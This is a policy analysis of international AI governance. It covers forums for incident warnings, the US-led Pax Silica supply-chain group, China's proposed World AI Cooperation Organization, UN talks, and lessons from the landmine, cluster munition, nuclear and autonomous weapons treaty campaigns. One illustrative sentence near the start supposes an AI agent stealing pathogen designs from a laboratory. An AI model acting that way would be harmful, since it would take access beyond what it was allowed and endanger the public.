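| Secret warnings about attackers and software flaws | Allies with strong cyber agencies, and developers | Five Eyes | Most potential victims, until the allies publish advice |
| AI-assisted cybercrime | Countries with attackers, victims or servers | Police contacts under the cybercrime treaties | Governments that protect attackers |
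| AI-assisted biological attacks | Every country that sells the necessary materials | Australia Group, then the Biological Weapons Convention | China in the first, inspections in the second |

These forums can work at the same time, and a single incident may need several of them. For example, if an AI agent stole designs for a pathogen from a Chinese laboratory, the United States might alert China first, then US allies, and finally DNA suppliers everywhere.

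### Whether bilateral deals crowd out wider ones

Supporters of universal rules have reason to worry about a deal between the two strongest powers, the United States and China. Davis's concern about trade talks could also apply to AI. Once the two countries have dealt with the dangers they fear from each other, they may see little need to bargain over the dangers that worry everyone else. The opposite view is that other governments can't achieve much until the United States and China agree.

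Cold War history gives some support to the second view. Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which they then opened to all states. In 1967, the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also had a wider successor, although it took four decades. In 2014, 21 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea.

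Other deals between a few countries did not win wider agreement. In 2007, the United States and Russia invited other countries to join their ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. None did, and the treaty ended in 2019. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated the core of an accord among themselves. Several excluded governments objected, and the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

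None of these cases clearly shows the effect of a bilateral deal. The hotline and the test ban both followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the hotline may not have led to the test ban. The evidence on AI is too recent to settle the matter, but it doesn't yet support the claim that bilateral deals crowd out wider agreements. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, three months before it agreed to AI talks with China, so those talks can't explain its vote. Better evidence of crowding out would be a government that stopped supporting a wider agreement because the bilateral channel seemed sufficient.

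Much probably depends on whether the two powers let other countries take part. Brookings lists expanding to international cooperation among the issues the two powers' dialogue still has to address, and 玉渊谭天 calls for more countries to have a say. One way to begin may be to follow a nuclear precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that may be physically affected by a nuclear accident.

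The United States and China could add a similar duty to their channel, requiring whichever country sends an alert to also inform any third country whose systems are involved. This would be a small burden on them and would give other governments a reason to want the channel to succeed. If the two powers also published their definition of a serious incident, other governments could use it to make their own promises more precise, including the incident reporting pledges in the Paris Declaration.

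## Forums for chips, computing power and access for poorer countries

A processor that one country is using is unavailable to the rest, unlike a warning about an AI incident, which many governments can use at once. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a UN agency's figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while over 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Countries that hold a scarce part of the supply chain have joined a coalition led by the United States. Those that want more access have mostly looked to China or the UN.

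### The Pax Silica group

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI hardware, from minerals and energy to chip factories and shipping. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. He told Congress that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", according to New India Abroad. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he also said that American-led systems must become the global default. The aim is therefore both to keep supplies flowing and to compete with China. This is not the first such attempt, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026).

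Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* notes that India and Brazil were not in the initial group. India has since joined.

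Reports of the group's size vary, partly because governments have signed three different texts.

| Text | Date | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Seven governments at first, 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | The United States and 34 others |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | The United States and nine others |

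The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members but omits Chile, El Salvador and Panama, which Tanner and colleagues include among the ten partners that joined at the June summit. Adding those three gives 23 countries, none of them African, and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

Reports differ on how many governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's release, as described in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing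 the Financial Times, counted nine.

These governments agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications, and sensitive technology, meaning goods, software and know-how that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. They proposed five working groups on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI across the economy, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and the security and resilience of the technology. They have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding export restrictions, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("US signs AI supply-chain security declaration with nine countries, EU prepares to follow").

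The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, are two of the most important governments, but neither is among the ten. The same Chinese article cites a report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would probably sign within days. But on 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still mentioned only nine partners.

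Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries had complained before the signing about vague definitions, risks to their freedom to regulate and the term "superintelligence". The complaint about regulation concerns real interests and may be hard to resolve. The objection to "superintelligence" should have been easy to resolve, and an organiser who needs the Dutch government's signature has little reason to risk losing it over a word.

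### Why producers keep the group small

A small group suits supply chains because a few countries make most of the critical parts. As an invented example, suppose that producing a chip takes five steps, each with a single supplier that has a 5 percent chance of a serious interruption in any year. The whole chain would then run without serious interruption in about 77 percent of years. A second, independent supplier for each step would raise this to about 99 percent, and a third to about 99.9 percent. Most of the group's gain therefore comes from its first few well-chosen members, and a country that supplies none of the steps adds nothing to the chain's reliability.

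A war in East Asia could stop several suppliers at once, so the group needs members in different regions. It also needs members that make no chips but control a shipping route. The State Department has chosen one such country, Panama, for a trial of a system that would verify cargoes of chips and minerals and speed up trusted shipments.

Members can also discuss shortages and weak points more frankly in a small group. A supply agreement has fewer free-riders than an agreement on restraint because producers can refuse to sell. But the group has to offer something worth joining for. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this the department had committed or spent. The Panama trial could receive up to $50 million, although the public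 listing gave its estimated total funding as $0.

### What exclusion costs

Countries outside Pax Silica still need chips, which they have to buy from its members or from China. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Leaving out a close ally with little to add may do almost no harm to the supply chain, but it could make it harder for the United States to get that ally's support on another AI issue later.

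Exclusion also gives China an argument to make to the countries left out. After the San Francisco signing, China's foreign ministry said that AI belonged to all humanity and that governments should not form closed circles. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". China has an obvious interest in criticising the group, because the group aims to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals. The criticism may still persuade a government that has no way to join.

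Membership can also provoke public opposition. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Members also can't be certain of getting the benefits they joined for. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A members-only benefit attracts few governments if they think the leading member might withhold it from members too.

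### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organization. China plans to put its headquarters in Shanghai.

China presents the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI capability and narrow what it calls the "intelligence gap". This appeals to governments with no chip industry, which have little to offer Pax Silica. They can already download a Chinese open-weight model and adapt it to a local language without asking permission. Some companies are also turning to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or more expensive.

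The organisation itself has offered much less so far. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models than through diplomacy. They also noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, which fits poorly with the appeal to poorer countries. These views come from a meeting with close ties to Washington, so the organisation's first budget will be better evidence. In late October the European Commission said it had received no formal invitation, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

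China will probably find it easier to give away models than chips. It has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and American export controls limit how many more it can buy. A country that joins for computing power may therefore have to wait, while one that wants help adapting models could benefit soon.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together those who have computing power and those who seek it. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at its first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. Countries could attend without choosing a side. El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, had joined Pax Silica less than two weeks earlier.

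The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building covers the computing power, training and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI.

This difference matters for anyone who wants votes, because only governments have them. If all 193 members of the General Assembly vote, an ordinary resolution needs 97 votes and one on an important question needs 129. The 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN could pass either kind alone. A company or campaign group that judged support by the submissions as a whole could easily write a proposal for the wrong audience. To win those 134 votes, it should open with what the proposal would do for countries that lack computing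 power and trained staff.

But a government that ranks safety second doesn't necessarily oppose safety rules. The ranking also doesn't show how it would vote on a particular text, or whether it would accept weaker safety terms in return for more aid. A majority made up of poorer countries could pass a resolution, but the United States could ignore it.

Some projects satisfy both priorities. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Paying for more teams in poorer countries would build capacity there and help other countries trace attacks that pass through poorer countries' networks. Testing models in local languages would also serve both priorities, because many models are less safe in languages with little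 training data.

The Dialogue cannot negotiate any of this. Governments designed it for discussion and gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), it is likely to be most useful for connecting smaller initiatives, under a proposal called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Costa Rica, another Pax Silica member, suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can read. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the current mandate does not provide for a third.

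### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, with some attending online. They did not plan to negotiate a text. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

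Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI work, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Pooling saves money when countries need processors at different times. Suppose ten countries each need 100 GPUs one day in five. They would need 1,000 GPUs if they bought separately, each idle 80 percent of the time, but only 200 if they could take turns perfectly. Real demand would overlap, so a working pool would need more than 200.

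The members of a regional pool would have to decide who gets priority when demand is high, and how to stop the host country from cutting off the others in a dispute. They would still have to buy the GPUs, most likely from an American company under American export rules. The pool would reduce the cost of access much more than it would reduce dependence on the countries that control the supply chain.

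At the close of the summit, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. He has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

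A voluntary framework of that kind could be ready by November 2027, since the UN and the testing network have already published much of the technical material. Independent oversight will take longer if it means inspecting companies that their home governments don't want inspected. The request will also need a new sponsor once Guterres leaves office. Because the Dialogue can't negotiate, the General Assembly would have to give the work to another body.

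### Trading access for safety commitments

Issue linkage means negotiating two subjects together so that each side concedes on the one where it has less to lose. Here, countries with computing power would provide access to it, and countries without it would support safety measures in return. The access would be a side payment in computing power or technical help instead of money.

Suppose a poorer country would lose 2 by reporting AI incidents and checking who rents its data centres, and a richer country would gain 5 as a result. Suppose also that the richer country would lose 3 by supplying computing time to the poorer one, which would gain 4. Neither country will act alone, since it would only lose, but if they trade, each gains 2.

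In return for access, a poorer country can vote for a resolution, prosecute people who attack foreign computers or refuse to host stolen model weights, even if it has no frontier developer. These measures do more against misuse than against loss of control, so an access deal can't replace an agreement with the countries where developers train frontier models.

Camelli and de Mooij propose putting access and safety into a single UN roadmap. One annex would set out a common system for evaluating frontier models, and another would provide regional hubs, shared computing power, datasets in many languages and possibly a voluntary fund. They argue that work on climate change, migration and health advanced only once governments had combined scattered initiatives into one agreement. A combined agreement makes it harder for one side to collect its benefits and leave. But it can also delay the easy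 parts until governments settle the hardest ones, so it may be better to let each annex take effect separately once both sides have accepted the whole agreement.

The bigger danger is that neither side delivers, because each may wait for the other to act first. In the example, if the richer country provides all the computing time first, the poorer one has already gained 4 and can skip the work of reporting. If the poorer country acts first, the richer one gets 5 and can keep its processors.

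Delivering in stages reduces the temptation to cheat. If the two countries split the deal into four equal parts, a poorer country that takes the first part of the computing time and then stops gains only 1, compared with 2 for completing the deal. It still does better by cheating on the last part, which would give it 1 instead of 0.5, so a deal that both sides expect to renew is safer than one with a fixed end.

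Rich countries have a mixed record of keeping promises to poorer ones. The ozone fund paid for specific changes that both sides could check. For climate finance, rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year by 2020, but according to the OECD they first reached that amount in 2022. They had not agreed in advance which loans and private investments would count, and poorer countries disputed the totals. In an AI agreement, rich countries could avoid some of these problems by promising a stated number of processor hours, which is easier to check than a total that includes loans and private investments.

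Access can also create the danger that the safety commitments are supposed to prevent. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Unlike Canada, a supplier of computing time over the internet can watch for misuse and suspend the service. But recipients have good reason to distrust a service that a foreign government can switch off, and many would prefer processors on their own territory. A pool of computing power that several countries own, with published rules for suspending a user, might be acceptable to both suppliers and recipients.

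Competition between the two powers makes linkage more expensive for the richer country. Suppose China offered the poorer country computing time worth 3 with no safety conditions, and the poorer country could accept only one offer. It would choose China's, because the linked deal leaves it with 2. The richer country could still win by offering computing time worth slightly more than 5, which at the same rate would cost it about 3.8 and leave it a gain of about 1.2. If China's offer were worth 5, the richer country would lose by matching it. A coalition that wants safety commitments from poorer countries may therefore need to reach an understanding with China about conditions, or at least offer a more useful service.

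Governments can also set conditions for selling in their markets. In Bridgetown, President Macron argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to sell. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a buyer's right to cut off an AI model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could give up sales there and lose little revenue. Developers would have more reason to accept the condition if all the Caribbean states wrote it into their public contracts.

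None of these forums is ideal for negotiating access and safety together. Pax Silica has most of the suppliers but few of the poorest countries, and the Chinese organisation has no Western members. The G20 under Britain's chairmanship may be the best compromise, since its members could each announce offers of computing time even if they failed to agree on a joint declaration.

Organisers could start with a single region and two or three suppliers. For example, Britain and Japan could pay for GPU hours and an incident response team in the Caribbean, and the recipients could agree to report serious AI incidents in a common format. If the suppliers released the hours every three months and the recipients published their reports on the same dates, other governments could see within a year whether both sides were keeping the agreement.

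## Campaigns that went ahead without the great powers

When the strongest states refuse a rule, the governments that want it can keep negotiating with them or agree on it among themselves. Campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons each produced a treaty by going ahead without the states that refused. The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, has kept its main talks in a forum where any state can block them. The four campaigns offer evidence of how fast a core group can move by itself and how much its rules affect the states that stay out.

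### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on them or comes close, often years after a war has ended. Governments first tried to limit them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. The parties reviewed the mine rules by consensus between September 1995 and May 1996. The revised rules still allowed armies to use mines that metal detectors could find, and gave governments up to nine years to comply with some of the new limits.

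Six nongovernmental organisations had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. During the review, campaigners met privately with the few governments that favoured a total ban, and Canada offered to host a strategy meeting. It opened in Ottawa on 3 October 1996, with 50 governments taking part and 24 observing. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all back to sign a ban by the end of 1997, though he had warned almost none of them beforehand.

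The core group, which included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway and South Africa, then moved quickly. Austria wrote a draft, and 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. In June, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels that committed them to a complete ban, and the organisers required governments to sign it before they could join the final negotiations. These took place in Oslo in September, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States arrived late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused and adopted the treaty on 18 September without the United States.

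In Ottawa that December, 122 states signed the treaty. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and requires parties to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. It allows no reservations. It took effect on 1 March 1999, after receiving the required 40 ratifications. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined.

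The order of decisions mattered as much as the speed. The organisers first fixed the aim and the deadline, then admitted governments that accepted both, and settled the details last. Under the CCW, by contrast, governments that opposed a ban had helped decide whether to discuss one.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and the ones that fail to explode work much like landmines. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 gave campaigners an opportunity to press for a ban. When the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not agree that November to negotiate one, Norway announced that it would start talks of its own.

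Norway copied the Canadian method closely for cluster munitions. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments at a meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru took drafts through meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. In Dublin, 107 governments adopted the text on 30 May 2008, and 94 signed it that December. It entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications.

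The core group made one large concession. Under Article 21, a party must discourage other states from using cluster munitions, but its forces may still fight alongside theirs. Without this clause, Britain and other American allies would probably have stayed out. Organisers of an AI agreement might need a similar clause for allies that share intelligence or military software with the United States.

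### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear campaign faced a deadlocked forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. According to a United Nations transcript, New Zealand complained in 2025 that the conference requires strict consensus "even for procedural matters".

Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, which let governments without nuclear weapons speak about them with some authority. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then took a resolution to start negotiations on a ban to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It passed in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

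| Treaty | Decision to go ahead | Text adopted | In force | Time from decision to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 2 years 5 months |
| Cluster munitions | November 2006 | May 2008 | August 2010 | 3 years 9 months |
| Nuclear weapons | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 | 4 years 1 month |

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. By October 2025 the treaty had 95 signatories and 74 parties, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. That December, the General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the treaty by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Support has hardly changed since 2017. The parties make up more than a third of all states, the share at which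 Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might begin to cascade, but this norm has not spread to the states that matter most to it.

### Autonomous weapons in two forums

The CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a standing group of government experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). At the review conference of December 2021, Russia and the United States opposed a mandate for a treaty. Amnesty International UK compared the deadlock with the conditions that led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and reported that campaigners now thought a separate process might be necessary. Fortune (2021) reported that some people even saw the failure as the best opportunity in years.

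The governments that wanted a treaty kept negotiating in the CCW instead of following Canada's example. They also took the issue to the General Assembly, where Austria put forward a resolution in 2023. In the Assembly, a committee votes on a disarmament resolution first, and the full membership votes some weeks later.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
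| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The totals barely changed, but some important countries changed their votes. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that India voted against the first resolution, and Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that it abstained on the second. In 2025 India neither voted against the resolution nor abstained. The United States did not oppose the first two resolutions but voted against the third, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China abstained all three times. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported a further resolution in committee.

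A vote in favour committed a government to little. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, only called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". That left the decision with the CCW, the forum with the veto. But Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* notes that the Assembly track brought all states into the discussion for the first time, at talks in New York in 2025.

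Support inside the CCW was growing too. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### The review conference of November 2026

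That October, seven countries proposed holding 25 days of negotiations and submitting a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day.

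*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed over the week. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

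The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. In 2023, its president and the UN Secretary-General had asked governments to finish a treaty by 2026, according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Swiss are right that consensus ruled out anything stronger, but the majority made nearly all the concessions, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

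The majority of states could now leave the current talks and negotiate elsewhere. JURIST cites the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That is about twice the number that took part in Ottawa in October 1996, although being "open to" talks is a weaker commitment than signing the Brussels declaration. A host government could invite these states to a conference, or the General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* mentions regional groups in Latin America and Africa that have called for regulation.

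Governments hesitate partly because more of them want these weapons for themselves. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Changing forums does not remove that fear. In 2023 the Netherlands started a separate series of summits on military AI, without a CCW-style veto, but the United States and China both declined to sign the 2026 text. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security.

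Governments that leave would also have to decide how much a treaty should cover. Some states want rules only for "lethal" autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* points out that the states behind the three earlier bans refused to regulate only some types of a weapon. A narrow treaty might keep a few military powers in the negotiations, but a core group that goes ahead without them has no reason to make that concession.

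### Whether states outside the treaties changed their conduct

The landmine treaty offers the best evidence that a ban can influence states that reject it. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that it changed what even the United States regarded as acceptable. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, its forces are known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's own research project, reports that about 40 of the more than 50 countries that once made mines have stopped, including a few that never joined the treaty, such as Egypt and Israel.

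Legal trade in mines has almost disappeared, but the treaty isn't the only reason. The United States suspended exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty was signed, and Russia and China also adopted partial limits before the signing. The campaign, which also began in 1992, may have influenced these decisions, but governments had other reasons to make them. A ban may attract the most support when states are already losing interest in the weapon.

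The stockpile figures need similar care. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which is a clear result. Much of the apparent fall among non-parties comes from China, which said in 2014 that it held fewer than 5 million mines, when campaigners had once assumed 110 million. Nobody outside China knows how much of the difference came from destruction and how much from a bad first estimate.

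The hardest test of the treaty is whether governments stop using mines. By the mid-2010s, Landmine Monitor could confirm new use by only a handful of governments a year, including Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty. But after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia laid mines across large areas of the country. In the United States, President Obama restricted American use of mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed in 2024 to supply mines to Ukraine.

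The Convention on Cluster Munitions shows the same pattern. The United States decided in 2008 to give up its least reliable cluster munitions by 2018, then cancelled the deadline in 2017. It began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the war. No party to the convention is known to have used them since joining.

There is even less sign that the nuclear ban has restrained any state that has the weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of China's arsenal rose from 350 warheads in January 2021, the month the treaty took effect, to 600 in January 2025. The other nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

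Non-parties seem to have changed their behaviour most when doing so meant giving up little. These changes still have some value, because a government may give up a marginally useful weapon to avoid criticism, but they are a poor basis for expecting a government to give up something it considers essential.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, no state had left the landmine treaty. That March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, and Finland announced a similar plan in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. These withdrawals reduced the number of parties to 161. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

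Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and it bars a withdrawal from taking effect while the withdrawing state is at war.

Only five of the mine ban treaty's 166 parties left, and in December 2025 the General Assembly still supported the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations. But the five were among the parties with the strongest military reasons to want mines, so their departure is more informative than the continued membership of countries that face no invasion. Four of the five had also abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, though only Poland among them did so the following year.

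Geography alone did not decide who left, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. It had led the cluster munitions campaign and hosted the landmine negotiations, so leaving would have damaged its reputation more. Giving exposed members of an AI coalition a leading part might make them more reluctant to leave, but the coalition should expect the greatest pressure on whichever member fears that a rival outside the agreement is pulling ahead.

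### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

Landmines were unusually easy to give up. In 1996, a Red Cross study of past wars found little evidence that mines had affected the outcome. That same year, 15 retired American commanders publicly supported a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War. No comparable group of insiders calls frontier AI useless. In its 2025 security strategy, the United States promises to dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Companies and governments also expect general-purpose models to be valuable far beyond the battlefield.

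The nuclear ban is therefore the closer precedent for a limit on frontier training. Both would require states to give up something they consider vital to their security. A limit adopted by a core group without the United States and China would bind few of the developers it was meant for.

It is also harder to build a stigma around something people can't see. Campaigners could photograph a child who had lost a leg and identify the mine from its fragments. A training run takes place inside a data centre, and any harm it causes may come later or not at all. Mines were also a finished product, so a treaty could define them in a sentence that remained accurate for decades, whereas a frontier model that looks dangerous this year may be ordinary in two years.

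These difficulties are smaller if the norm concerns a particular act. A breach of the rule "No software may choose to kill a person without human approval" is easier to recognise and condemn than a breach of a limit on model capability. So is publishing the weights of a model that can give practical help with making a pathogen. The autonomous weapons campaign targets such an act and has still made slow progress, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to stigmatise frontier training.

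### Companies, allies and buyers

Supporters of going ahead reply that a norm can work without a government's agreement if it influences the people that government relies on. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. Its sales depended on foreign customers and on approval from Washington, and it said the political climate had made approval hard to get. Singapore never joined either ban, but its main arms manufacturer, ST Engineering, said in 2015 that it no longer made mines or cluster munitions. Norway's state investment fund had refused to hold its shares. In January 2018, six months after the Netherlands voted against the nuclear ban, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons.

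A great power's allies can restrict its weapons on their own territory. The United States removed its landmines from Italy, Norway and Spain after those countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty. But some of the cluster munitions it later sent to Ukraine came from an American depot in Germany, and the German government did not stop the transfer, although Germany is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

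AI developers face some of the same pressures. They need foreign customers, investors and data centres, and many of their employees care about how people use their models. In 2018, after thousands of its staff protested a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. A company under competitive pressure can change its own policy much more easily than a government can leave a treaty, so campaigners would do better to get such promises into contracts and law.

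Buyers' influence depends on whether a company can treat them differently from its other customers. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 40 of it from the coalition's members, and would have to spend 10 to meet the coalition's rules in all its products. It would comply rather than lose the 40. But if it could make a special version for members at a cost of 3, it would do that and leave its other products unchanged. Members therefore gain more from conditions that apply to the whole company, such as how it guards model weights, than from conditions on the product they buy.

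The 21 governments that called for stronger oversight of frontier AI in September 2026 could put conditions like these in their own public contracts without waiting for the United States or China. But a company that sells mostly to its home government would have little reason to accept the conditions.

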